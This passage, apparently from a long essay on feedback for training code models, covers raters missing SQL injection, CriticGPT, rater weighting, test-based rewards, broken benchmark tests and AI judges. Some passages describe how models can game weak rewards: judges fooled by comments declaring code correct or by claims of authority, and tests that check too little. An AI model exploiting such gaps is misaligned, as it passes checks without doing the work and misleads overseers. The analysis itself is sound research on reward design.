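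Running the code helps most with flaws that show up on ordinary input, and SQL injection isn't one of them. Suppose a share x of raters try `O'Brien`, see Response A crash and choose Response B, while the rest still choose A 80% of the time. A then gets 0.8 × (1 − x) of the votes, so B wins only if x is above 37.5%. Few raters will think to try an apostrophe, but the rating form could list one as an input to try. This would take almost no effort, but someone has to know which inputs matter, and that person could also write a test.

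The main drawbacks of running the code are that it requires isolated environments and takes more of the raters' time. BigCodeArena supports ten languages and eight environments. A change to a large existing project would be much harder to set up than a self-contained game.

### Bug reports from another model

A rater who doesn't know what to look for could get a second opinion from a model. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI trained to read a request and an answer, quote lines from the answer and comment on what is wrong with them. One request was for a function that opens files only if they are inside the directory `/safedir`. The code in the answer checked whether the file's path started with `/safedir`. CriticGPT pointed out that files in a directory with a similar name would also pass the check. The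 path of a file in `/safedir_old`, for example, starts with the same characters.

The training is interesting in its own right, because it deals with the problem of raters who can't see the flaw:

1. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written and inserted subtle bugs. They described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. OpenAI also asked them to run an existing critic on the code three times and check that it missed the bug at least once.
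2. The same contractors then compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one made from their own description. They rated whether each critique named the bug, missed anything serious, complained about trivia or invented problems, and how good it was overall.
3. OpenAI trained a reward model on the overall ratings and used PPO to train the critic.
4. When someone asks CriticGPT for a critique, a search procedure generates 28 candidates. It picks one by adding a bonus for every comment to the reward model's score.

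A contractor who has planted a bug knows whether a critique found it. Contractors agreed with one another much more when they had a known bug for reference. Critics trained only on unaltered code did far worse in automated evaluations.

For comparison, OpenAI had contractors from the same pool write critiques. The contractors reported a median of five years of Python experience, could run the code and took a median of about 50 minutes per critique. On code with natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one in 62.8% of comparisons. On code with inserted bugs, they preferred the model's critique more than 80% of the time, and it caught many more of the bugs than the contractors did. An earlier rater had spotted each of the natural bugs, so the 62.8% doesn't cover flaws that raters usually miss.

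McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments. The contractors also sometimes lacked the knowledge they needed, for instance of a particular Python library, and some bugs were hard.

CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. Critiques with more comments listed more real bugs but also more imaginary ones. Developers can adjust this balance with the bonus in the last step, but the researchers didn't know which setting would give the best preference labels. To find out, they would have had to repeat the whole data collection for each setting.

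People could filter out some of the false reports. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some and occasionally added their own. Their critiques were more complete than those of people working alone. They contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own critiques, but more than unaided people's. Raters preferred them to unaided critiques 60.4% of the time, about as often as they preferred CriticGPT's own critiques to unaided ones.

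These results concern the quality of critiques, but preference training depends on how well raters choose between answers. An appendix reports an experiment on such choices. Contractors were shown two programs for a hard competition problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. Showing them a critique of each program did not help significantly.

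A simple calculation suggests how a critic can find many bugs and still be little help with a comparison. Suppose the critic reports a serious bug in a share d of wrong programs and, mistakenly, in a share f of correct ones. A rater who relies on the critic picks the program without a reported bug, and flips a coin if both or neither have one. The rater is then right with probability

½ + (d − f)/2

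With d = 80% and f = 40%, the rater is right 70% of the time. If f rises to 70%, this falls to 55%, even though the critic still finds four bugs in five. A knowledgeable rater can do better by checking the critic's reports, but less knowledgeable raters, who need the critic most, are the least able to check them.

The critic in that experiment was an early version without the search step, and it produced only one critique per program. McAleese and colleagues suspect that it couldn't find the bugs in such hard problems at all. A critic built on a 2026 model would probably find more of them, so the detection rates are out of date, but the dependence on d − f still holds.

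Using a critic also changes the kind of error in the labels. If three raters see the same critique and it misses the injection flaw, their votes are no longer independent, and a majority vote corrects fewer errors. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may introduce new consistent biases. They did not train a coding model on the assisted labels, so it remained unknown whether CriticGPT would have led to better code.

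### Is the choice about a fact or a taste?

Before developers can choose the right raters, they have to decide why a rater's opinion should count. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three answers in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Under the extension model, raters stand in for the developers and should choose as the developers would. Under the evidence model, a rater's choice is evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Under the authority model, raters have a right to decide because they represent the public. Coyne classifies InstructGPT as mainly an extension project, because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences.

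Whether the code in a response lets an attacker read someone else's data is a question of fact, so a rater's vote on it is useful only if they can find out the answer. For this question, a project should look for raters with the relevant expertise and give their votes more weight.

How many comments a function should have is largely a matter of taste, so hiring better programmers would not have made the three raters of the Fibonacci pair agree. A company can settle such questions with a house style, which Coyne thinks is reasonable because the company has a legitimate interest in how its product behaves. Or it can survey a representative group of users, in which case removing the people who disagree with the majority would discard some of the information it wanted.

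The two database functions differ in both respects, so a single vote between them is both evidence about security and an expression of taste. Coyne's main recommendation is to separate such questions and give each its own raters, instructions and way of combining answers. He leaves open how to weigh the results against each other, so somebody still has to decide how much clarity is worth compared with security.

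Coyne also considers agreement between raters a suitable check on factual questions, because it suggests they are converging on something real. However, raters will also agree if they all miss the same flaw.

### Choosing and weighting raters

NVIDIA required raters for HelpSteer3-Preference to have work experience in software engineering, which is a sensible but broad qualification for answering factual questions. Most of Braz and colleagues' reviewers were experienced professionals, but few of those shown the missing range check noticed it. A project that needs security labels has to test raters specifically on finding security flaws.

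CriticGPT's training data suggests a way to test candidate raters. Someone inserts a security flaw into a sound function, and candidates compare the two versions. The developers know which version is flawed, so they don't have to grade candidates by their agreement with other raters. The test's quality depends on the flaws chosen, though, and inserted bugs can differ from the ones that models make.

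A cheaper idea is to estimate each rater's reliability from the labels themselves. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, do this while they fine-tune a model. REALM gives every rater a reliability β between 0 and 1 and assumes that

P(rater gives label y) = β × P(model gives y) + (1 − β)/K

where K is the number of possible labels. If β is close to 1, the model has to match the rater's labels to fit the data. If β is close to 0, the formula treats the labels as random guesses, and they hardly affect the model. Training adjusts the model and all the reliabilities together, and nobody has to supply a correct answer.

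REALM works well when some raters are careless. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested it on Wikipedia comments that crowd workers had labeled as personal attacks or not, using the 150 workers who agreed most with trusted labels and the 150 who agreed least. With one label per comment, their smaller model reached 92.4% accuracy with REALM, compared with 84.7% with ordinary fine-tuning. On a dataset whose raters were all about equally good, REALM made almost no difference.

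REALM was tested on classification and multiple-choice questions, with models of up to 780 million parameters, but not on reward models or RLHF. It had the most trouble estimating reliability when there were only two possible labels, as there are in most preference pairs.

One of their simulations shows what happens when most raters are wrong in the same way. It uses questions from PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical knowledge. One simulated rater answers correctly 90% of the time, and all the others only 10% of the time. Each question has a label from one rater.

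| Number of raters | Share of labels that are right | Accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy, REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 46.3% | 65.2% |
| 5 | 26% | 42.4% | 54.3% |
| 10 | 18% | 39.5% | 43.6% |

With three raters, REALM came close to the 67.7% that the same model reached with correct labels. This is surprising because the two bad raters follow the same wrong rule, so the labels alone give more reason to trust them than the good rater. The pretrained model probably led REALM to favor the good rater. It could already answer some of the questions correctly, and its first guesses matched the good rater's labels more often.

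Another result fits this explanation. When the reliabilities could change only slowly, REALM's accuracy on PIQA fell to about 41%, because the model learned from the wrong labels before the reliabilities had changed enough to limit their effect. With ten raters, even REALM did worse than guessing.

An older method, published by Dawid and Skene in 1979, estimates each rater's error rates by comparing several people's labels for the same item, without help from a pretrained model. When all three simulated raters labelled every PIQA question, fine-tuning on the labels inferred by this method gave 35.1% accuracy, compared with 48.1% from training on all the labels.

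The same thing can happen to security experts in a milder form. Suppose that 90% of a project's pairs are ordinary ones, on which every rater agrees with the majority 90% of the time. The other 10% are like the pair of database functions, and the majority picks the tidy but injectable one. On these, non-experts agree with the majority 80% of the time and experts 5% of the time. Overall, non-experts agree with the majority 89% of the time and experts 81.5%.

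A common way to weight a vote is by the logarithm of the odds that the rater is right. If the project counts a rater as right when they agree with the majority, a non-expert's vote gets a weight of ln(0.89/0.11) = 2.09 and an expert's gets ln(0.815/0.185) = 1.48. An expert's vote then counts for about 30% less than a non-expert's, even on pairs where only the experts know the answer. If the project estimated the weights from the security pairs alone, the experts' weight would be negative, and every expert vote for the safe function would count as evidence for the one vulnerable to injection.

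Simple filters have a similar effect. For the earlier dataset in NVIDIA's series, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) used the same filter as HelpSteer3-Preference, which keeps the three closest judgements of each pair and drops the pair if even those are too far apart. Suppose four raters find Response A slightly better and an expert finds Response B much better. The filter discards the expert's judgement and keeps the pair as a vote for A. If there are only three raters, and two experts find B much better while the third rater finds A slightly better, the filter drops the whole pair, although the majority is right.

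This filtering raised agreement in HelpSteer2-Preference from 0.489 to 0.843 on the version of Cohen's kappa described earlier, and removing pairs with an average of zero raised it to 0.878. The researchers present this as a sign of good reliability, and for general requests it may well be. They also report that Llama 3 models with 70 billion parameters scored no more than 60% on the hard chat part of RewardBench after training on three older preference datasets, and over 80% after training on HelpSteer2. They attribute the difference to the quality of the data. But the datasets also contain different prompts and responses, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. Neither the agreement scores nor these benchmark results measure whether raters noticed what was wrong with a piece of code.

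Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also tried weighting that doesn't depend on the majority. They multiplied each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, so "much better" counted three times as much as "slightly better". This raised a reward model's overall score on RewardBench from 91.5 to 92.7.

Weighting each vote by the strength of the preference could help experts when they are in the minority. If 80% of raters find Response A slightly better (weight 1) and 20% find B much better (weight 3), the votes balance at a score gap of ln(0.8 × 1 / (0.2 × 3)) = 0.29 in favour of A, compared with 1.39 without weighting. With these weights, B would win with just over 25% of the votes. But the benefit disappears if non-experts vote just as strongly on readability, as the HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines allow.

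### Asking about security separately

When raters choose only which response is better overall, one may judge by tidiness and another by security. They could instead choose separately which response is more correct, more secure and clearer. Developers could then fit a score for each property and decide themselves how to combine them.

Whether this helps depends on what raters do when they can't answer. Suppose 20% of raters are security experts, who pick the safe function 95% of the time on the security question. On the clarity question, 90% of all raters pick the tidy function, which gives it a log-odds gap of 2.20. The project adds the gaps from the two questions with equal weight, then trains with β = 0.5 a model that starts out equally likely to write either function.

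| What non-experts do on the security question | Security answers for the safe function | Combined gap | Optimal odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose "cannot tell", which the project leaves out | 95% | 0.75 for safe | 4.5 to 1 for safe |
| Guess, or declare a tie that counts half for each | 59% | 1.83 for tidy | 39 to 1 for tidy |
| Pick the tidy function 80% of the time because it looks better made | 35% | 2.82 for tidy | 279 to 1 for tidy |

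With the same raters and a single overall question, the earlier calculation gave odds of 3.4 to 1 for the tidy function. Asking separate questions makes the safe function win only if raters who can't judge security skip the security question. If they answer it, the result is worse than with a single question. Even with double the weight on security, the odds in the middle row would still be 19 to 1 for the tidy function.

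The form should offer both "equally secure" and "cannot tell" as answers. A rater who has checked both functions and found no difference has evidence that the security gap is small, but one who doesn't know how to check has no evidence. The developers in CodePrefBench called a tie on most security pairs, yet none of them reported low confidence, so some raters will choose the wrong answer even when the form offers both. Asking them to describe what they checked might help.

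There is a reasonable case for not letting raters declare a tie. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues left out that option because they wanted raters to look harder at small differences. Even among pairs whose two responses had the same helpfulness score, the raters' combined verdict favoured one response 45.5% of the time. Forcing a choice makes sense when a closer look would reveal the difference, but it produces noise, or worse, when the rater lacks the knowledge to see it.

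Their form let raters choose "neither response is valid" or skip a task they felt unable to judge. But skipping loses too much information, because a rater who can't assess security may still have a good opinion about clarity.

Tests of rating each aspect of a response separately have had mixed results. Coyne cites *Unpacking DPO and PPO* as evidence that separate ratings work better than overall ones. But in HelpSteer2-Preference, a reward model trained to predict only helpfulness scored 93.0 on RewardBench, while one trained to predict five attributes scored 92.4. Neither model was trained on security ratings, so the comparison can't show whether they would have helped.

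Gehrmann's *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) gives another reason to ask narrow questions. He found that an older model trained specifically to judge whether a source article supports a summary still did better at that task than general-purpose language models, including GPT-5.

### Written reasons

Many projects also ask raters to explain their choice. Writing the explanation takes time, but it lets someone else check the work. For CriticGPT, more experienced reviewers checked random samples of the contractors' ratings and explanations, covering 14% of the median contractor's tasks.

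Explanations could also show which quality a rater was judging. If a rater prefers Response A because "the comments make it easy to follow", a project could use that vote as a label for clarity and leave it out of the security score. If the stated reason is the real one, this would provide some of the benefit of asking about each quality separately, without collecting new ratings.

Raters' written justifications have worked less well as training text. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained one model to write the raters' justification before naming a winner, and another to name the winner directly. The first scored 88.1 on RewardBench and the second 90.0. The gap was largest in the category that includes code, where they scored 84.9 and 90.9. Both did worse than reward models that output only a score. A rater who misses a vulnerability will also leave it out of the justification, and a model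 that imitates the justification learns to leave it out too.

Developers could use both written reasons and "cannot tell" answers to find the pairs that someone else needs to judge. If 20% of raters are experts and each pair goes to three raters chosen at random, about half of all pairs (0.8³ = 51%) would get no expert, and so no usable answer about security. Sending only those pairs to a specialist costs much less than having specialists rate everything, but it works only if the first three raters admit that they don't know.

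## What can tests and AI judges do that human raters cannot?

A specialist who rates pairs has to look for the same flaw in every new pair. If the specialist writes a test instead, a computer can check any number of programs for that flaw, and other people's votes can't cancel the result.

### Rewards from tests

Reinforcement learning from test results replaces the learned reward with the outcome of running the code:

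1. The policy writes several programs for the same request, say eight.
2. The training software runs each program against a set of tests in an isolated environment.
3. A program that passes every test earns a reward of 1, and any other program earns 0.
4. The algorithm makes programs more likely if they scored above the average for that request, and less likely if they scored below it.

If two of the eight programs pass, the average reward is 0.25. Each passing program then has an advantage of 0.75, and each failing one has −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the rewards don't change the policy.

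Here are two tests for the database function, on a database whose only user is `alice`:

```python
def test_ordinary_names(conn):
    assert get_user(conn, "alice") == (1, "alice")
    assert get_user(conn, "zoe") is None

def test_hostile_name(conn):
    assert get_user(conn, "' OR '1'='1") is None
```

Response A (tidy, injectable) and Response B (cramped, safe) both pass the first test. If that is the only test, both earn 1 and the policy keeps its starting odds, just as it does when raters choose at random. Only Response B passes the second test, because Response A returns the row for `alice` to someone who typed a fragment of SQL. With both tests, B earns 1 and A earns 0. At β = 0.5 and equal starting odds, the optimal policy then favours B by e^(1/0.5), or about 7.4 to 1. A larger reward or a smaller β would increase this ratio.

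One author who knows about injection is enough to get this result, whereas more than 40% of raters had to be experts in the earlier example. The comments in Response A do not affect the result.

The policy can learn to write safe functions only if it already writes one now and then. If all eight programs are injectable, they all fail the second test, and there is nothing to reinforce. That test also checks only the input it contains. A function that returns `None` for any name containing ` OR ` passes both tests, but an attacker can bypass it by typing `or` in lower case, which SQL treats the same way.

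Tests avoid the limits of human raters but are limited by what the people writing them know. Someone who has never heard of injection won't write a test for it. Training on too few tests can even make things worse. In an experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, rewarding a model for passing two easy tests led to wrong programs that people approved more often.

### When the tests are wrong

*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) identifies running code against tests as the dominant source of reward in training for code. It also notes that this method requires somebody to supply the tests and only works on code that can run on its own, whereas most real code depends on other files and libraries. Developers can also reward speed, but measured running times are noisy unless the code runs in a tightly controlled environment.

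Developers who lack tests can have a language model write them. Paul and colleagues warn that many such methods are circular, because they check generated programs and generated tests against each other, and that the resulting tests can be brittle or wrong. Suppose a model writes ten versions of the database function, eight of them vulnerable to injection, and the developers keep only tests that most versions pass. They would throw away the test that attempts an injection, because only two versions pass it. This is the same mistake as discarding an expert rater who disagrees with the majority.

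Even tests that people wrote for real projects are often unsuitable for grading models' code. The best evidence comes from benchmarks, which are used to evaluate finished models, not to train them. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI examined the 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those tasks, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI recommended using SWE-bench Pro instead.

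Later in 2026, OpenAI also withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. In that benchmark, a model changes an existing project, and tests check both the new feature and what worked before. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 tasks judged broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review judged 249 broken (34.1%).

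The problems fell into four groups:

- tests that demand details the request never mentioned, such as one particular way of implementing the feature;
- requests that leave out requirements which the tests enforce;
- tests that check too little, so that an incomplete change passes;
- requests that point towards the wrong behaviour.

OpenAI attributes these problems to the source of the tasks. A project's developers write tests to confirm one specific change, often after a long discussion that isn't given to the model. Training tasks built from the same kind of material probably have similar flaws unless someone removes them, though the audit did not cover any training tasks.

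These flaws would harm training in different ways. A test that rejects every program wastes computing power but doesn't change the policy, because all the advantages are zero. A test that demands an unmentioned detail rewards programs that happen to include it. A test that checks too little is most like a rater who misses a flaw, because complete and incomplete changes earn the same reward. The engineers named checking too little as the most common problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents did so in only 4.1%.

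### Preference pairs without raters

A test evaluates a single program. Developers can also create preference pairs without asking anyone to compare programs, by pairing two versions of the same code when they already have reason to think one is better.

*Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, the source of CodePrefBench, describes two ways to do this, together called CodeFavor. The first starts from commits, the saved changes in a project's history. A language model with 70 billion parameters explains what each commit changed and discards trivial ones. For the rest, it writes a request that the code before and after the commit could both answer, rewrites both versions to bring out the difference, and names the criterion on which the newer one is better. The researchers turned 22,469 Python commits into 20,641 pairs this way.

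In the second method, a model with 8 billion parameters drafted answers to 50,661 coding requests, and the 70-billion-parameter model reviewed them. It judged about 18% good enough and revised the rest, which gave 41,595 pairs of a draft and its revision. The researchers removed the comments from these pairs, as they did for CodePrefBench.

They then trained judges with 7 to 12 billion parameters to pick the better program by a stated criterion. The best judge did slightly better across correctness, efficiency and security than the 70-billion-parameter model that had made the pairs. One of the judges cost about 120,000 times less per pair than three developers. But the drafts and reviews needed to come from different models. When the small model reviewed its own drafts, it approved more of them, and the average accuracy of a judge trained on the result fell from 75.3% to 68.2%.

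The best trained judge scored 64.8% on correctness, compared with 84.9% for the developers. The labels also rest on the assumption that the later version of the code was better, and nobody ran both versions to confirm it.

In a third method, a person or a model inserts a bug into correct code, and the original becomes the preferred response. OpenAI's contractors inserted bugs by hand for CriticGPT.

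All three methods can supply comparisons of Response A with Response C, the tidy and safe function. Because the two differ only in the query, these comparisons separate its effect from that of the comments. Such a pair can come from a commit that fixes only the query in A, or from inserting the flaw into C.

Paul and colleagues combined these sources on a much larger scale. They collected more than 350,000 pairs in eight programming languages from commits, programming contests and answers with inserted bugs. Each pair concerns one of five criteria. They used a commit only if several language models agreed that the change had a single clear purpose. They then trained reward models with the standard Bradley–Terry loss, usually with the criterion written into the prompt, so that one model can score the same program separately for security and for readability.

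The table shows how often reward models picked the better program on the researchers' own benchmark of about 8,900 pairs. Athene-RM-70B had the highest average among the existing models. The last column gives results for a version of the 8-billion-parameter Themis model trained only on pairs about correctness.

| Criterion | Athene-RM-70B | Themis 32B | Themis 8B | Themis 8B, correctness pairs only |
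|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 87.7% | 94.3% | 91.8% | 90.3% |
| Speed | 67.1% | 85.0% | 83.7% | 58.8% |
| Memory use | 77.2% | 95.2% | 92.0% | 70.1% |
| Readability and maintainability | 75.5% | 87.6% | 86.1% | 62.3% |
| Security | 78.3% | 94.6% | 93.3% | 75.6% |
| Average over all pairs | 81.2% | 91.8% | 89.8% | 78.6% |

The last column suggests that a reward model doesn't learn to recognise fast or readable code just by learning which programs work. Training on all five criteria improved every score, including correctness.

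Themis may beat Athene partly because many of the benchmark's pairs came from the same procedure as its training data, although from different projects and later years. For readability, the right answer is usually the version that a project's developers merged and kept, so 87.6% measures agreement with those developers. Paul and colleagues also tested the models on pairs altered with tricks known to fool AI judges. The largest Themis model was right 81% to 83% of the time, better than any other model they tried. They used their models only to score and rank existing programs, not to train a coding assistant.

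### Do AI judges choose as developers do?

Very simple tricks can fool AI judges. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) tested judges in five programming languages, using programs that differed only superficially. Longer variable names, comments declaring the code correct and claims of authority usually raised the judges' ratings. Every judge in the study was easily fooled, and larger models were not reliably harder to fool. So replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove the advantage that Response A gets from its comments.

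*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compares AI judges with developers at work. Its method, TRACE, uses about 500 choices from each of three settings. In completion, users picked which of two suggestions to insert into their file. In editing, they highlighted some code, described a change and chose between two results. In chat, they chose between two answers to a programming question. Thirteen judges tried to predict these choices. The language models saw each pair twice, once in each order.

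| Setting | Best judge, all pairs | Human annotators | Best judge, only pairs where order made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 60.8% | 83.3% | 68.1% |
| Editing | 47.0% | 66.7% | 56.1% |
| Chat | 57.6% | 70.0% | 67.4% |

The paper reports that the best judges are 12.4 to 22.5 points behind people. It gives the gap for editing as 15.9 points, but its own scores differ by 19.7. These gaps overstate how badly the judges understand code, because the first column evidently counts a language model's choice as a failure if it changes with the order of the pair. In editing, no language model scored above 41.6% on that measure, yet all of them were right more than half the time when they made the same choice in both orders. Two reward models, whose choices don't depend on the order, have the best scores for completion and editing in that column. On pairs where the order made no difference,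 the gaps between the best judge and people shrink to about 15, 11 and 3 points, though those pairs may also have been easier.

The human figures are also rough, because they rest on just 30 examples per setting. If the measured rate is 70%, the true rate could easily be 55% or 85%. People who hadn't written the request disagreed with the user in 17% to 33% of cases, so some of these choices probably depended on things only the user knew.

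To find out what lay behind the disagreements, Mittal and colleagues drew up a list of qualities for each setting. A language model marked which response in each pair had more of each quality. The researchers then fitted one logistic regression to the users' choices and one to each judge's, much as Sharma and colleagues did for sycophancy, and compared the weights. Eight qualities differed significantly:

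- In completion, judges gave too much weight to whether the code fitted its function and logic, and too little to whether it was explicit and clear.
- In editing, they also gave too little weight to clarity.
- In chat, they overvalued explanations of the code and undervalued detail specific to the user's problem.

"Too much" here means more than users gave. TRACE measures agreement with users, not whether the code works, so a judge that gives more weight to function than a hurried user does could provide better training feedback. In one editing example, the user preferred the version with more comments, while the judges preferred the one that handled errors more robustly. TRACE would count a reward model that agreed with that user as more accurate.

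In *CriterAlign*, Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026) tried to make an AI judge agree more often with people's votes without retraining it. They used BigCodeReward, the benchmark built from BigCodeArena's votes. The judge, a 32-billion-parameter model, first lists criteria that suit the task and compares the two responses on each. If it finds a tie, it splits that criterion into narrower ones. It then repeats the comparisons with the responses in reverse order, drops every criterion on which its verdict changes, and uses the rest to choose the better response.

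The judge also receives written advice about what people value. Another model produced this advice by reading a fifth of the dataset, comparing the votes with the judge's predictions and reasons, and summarising where they tended to differ. On the remaining 3,785 pairs, the judge's agreement with the votes rose from 60.4% to 66.3%.

Two of Li and colleagues' control experiments explain most of this. Giving the plain judge the advice distilled from human votes, without the procedure, brought it to 64.4%, so most of the gain came from the votes. The judge reached only 55.0% when it scored each response separately on a list of criteria, and 61.8% when it compared the two directly. Comparing is easier than scoring for this judge, as it was for the contractors who watched simulated robots in 2017. But advice distilled from votes also passes on the voters' blind spots. If most voters had chosen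 the injectable function for its comments, the advice would be to value comments more.

### When is a comparison the right kind of data?

If a test or tool can identify a good program, developers can train the model to imitate that program instead of using it in a preference pair. Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, compared the two approaches on six open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Despite the title, no human raters labelled the pairs. The researchers used tests to rank programs by correctness and counts of processor instructions to rank them by speed. For security, they made pairs by inserting vulnerabilities into sound code.

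Supervised fine-tuning used only the better program in each pair, while DPO used both. These results are for the largest model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. Except for security, each is the share of 500 problems for which at least one of five attempts succeeded.

| Goal | Starting model | Fine-tuning | DPO | Fine-tuning, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.8% | 27.0% | 25.4% | 25.8% |
| Secure (share of all answers) | 70.2% | 86.8% | 71.9% | 86.4% |
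| Correct, without code smells | 18.0% | 23.6% | 23.0% | 22.6% |
| Correct, and faster than the reference | 18.4% | 18.4% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Correct, and simpler than the reference | 6.6% | 22.8% | 18.6% | 20.4% |

DPO improved security by less than 2 points, while imitating the sound programs improved it by more than 16. The pattern was similar in the other five models. DPO's small gain is striking because the pairs contrasted a vulnerable program with a sound one, much like A and C, and in theory a model should learn the right lesson from such pairs.

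Yin and colleagues explain this with a small example. Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 30%, 20% and 50%, and the only training pair says that the first is better than the second. DPO's loss can fall to zero if the probabilities become 20%, 0% and 80%. The preferred answer has then become less likely too, and the third, which was never compared with anything, has gained the most. In their measurements, DPO made both answers in a pair less likely and moved probability to whatever was already most likely. Imitation can't fail this way because it directly raises the probability of the good answer.

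They argue that this movement is harmful when the preferred program is already as good as it can be, but could help when there may be a better one that nobody has found. They therefore expected fine-tuning alone to work best for correctness, security and code smells, and fine-tuning followed by DPO for speed, simplicity and brevity.

The evidence supports the first half of this claim better than the second. On speed, the combination solved the most problems for four of the six models, but only by one or two problems out of 500. On simplicity, fine-tuning alone solved more for five of the six. The paper reports better results for the combination on brevity.

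When a developer knows what a safe query looks like, the sensible first step is to include many safe queries in the demonstrations and test for unsafe ones. Comparisons make more sense when people can say which of two programs they would rather maintain but can't write the best one themselves. The study doesn't show how much comparisons help in that case, because tools ranked all the pairs and it didn't include reinforcement learning with fresh programs.

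### Dividing the work

Developers don't have to choose one source of reward. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to write four functions: A (tidy, injectable), B (cramped, safe), C (tidy, safe) and E (cramped, injectable). Tests give 1 to the safe functions and 0 to the others. Raters can't see the flaw, and their choices give the tidy functions a lead of 1.39. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy depends on how the developers combine the two rewards:

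| Reward | A | B | C | E | Injectable in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters only | 47% | 3% | 47% | 3% | 50% |
| Tests only | 6% | 44% | 44% | 6% | 12% |
| Tests plus raters | 11% | 5% | 83% | 1% | 12% |
| Raters' reward only for programs that pass | 1% | 6% | 93% | 1% | 2% |

In the last row, tidiness is rewarded only if the program passes the tests, so the raters' taste can no longer make up for a failed test. The raters then choose between two programs that both work, which they are good at. This protects only against flaws that the tests catch, because the policy learns about any other flaw from the raters alone.

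Published accounts from 2025 and 2026 describe roughly this division. Paul and colleagues report that tests supply most of the reward for code, but they rely on published research and so may miss what companies keep private. Wang, Zeng and colleagues still consider human feedback important where responses are hard to check. GitHub combines tests, a language model's scores and its own developers' opinions, while Cursor relies heavily on what users accept and keep.

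Tools can take over some of the work that remains for people, such as counting the independent paths through a function, flagging common code smells or measuring length. But these measurements are only proxies for quality, which people still have to judge. For example, the three raters of the Fibonacci pair disagreed about whether it had too many comments, and counting the comments would not have settled that. People also differ in how much explanation they want. Users in chat wanted shorter explanations than the judges did, and a novice might want longer ones.

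Design is even harder to check, because design problems often appear only when somebody has to change the code later. It is also hard to check whether an assistant has changed the right amount of a project. Asked to repair Response A, it could change the one line that builds the query or rewrite every database function in the project in the same style. Either change would pass the two tests above. The one-line repair is quicker to review, but the rewrite may remove the same flaw from a dozen other places. Which is better depends on whether the user wanted a repair or a clean-up.
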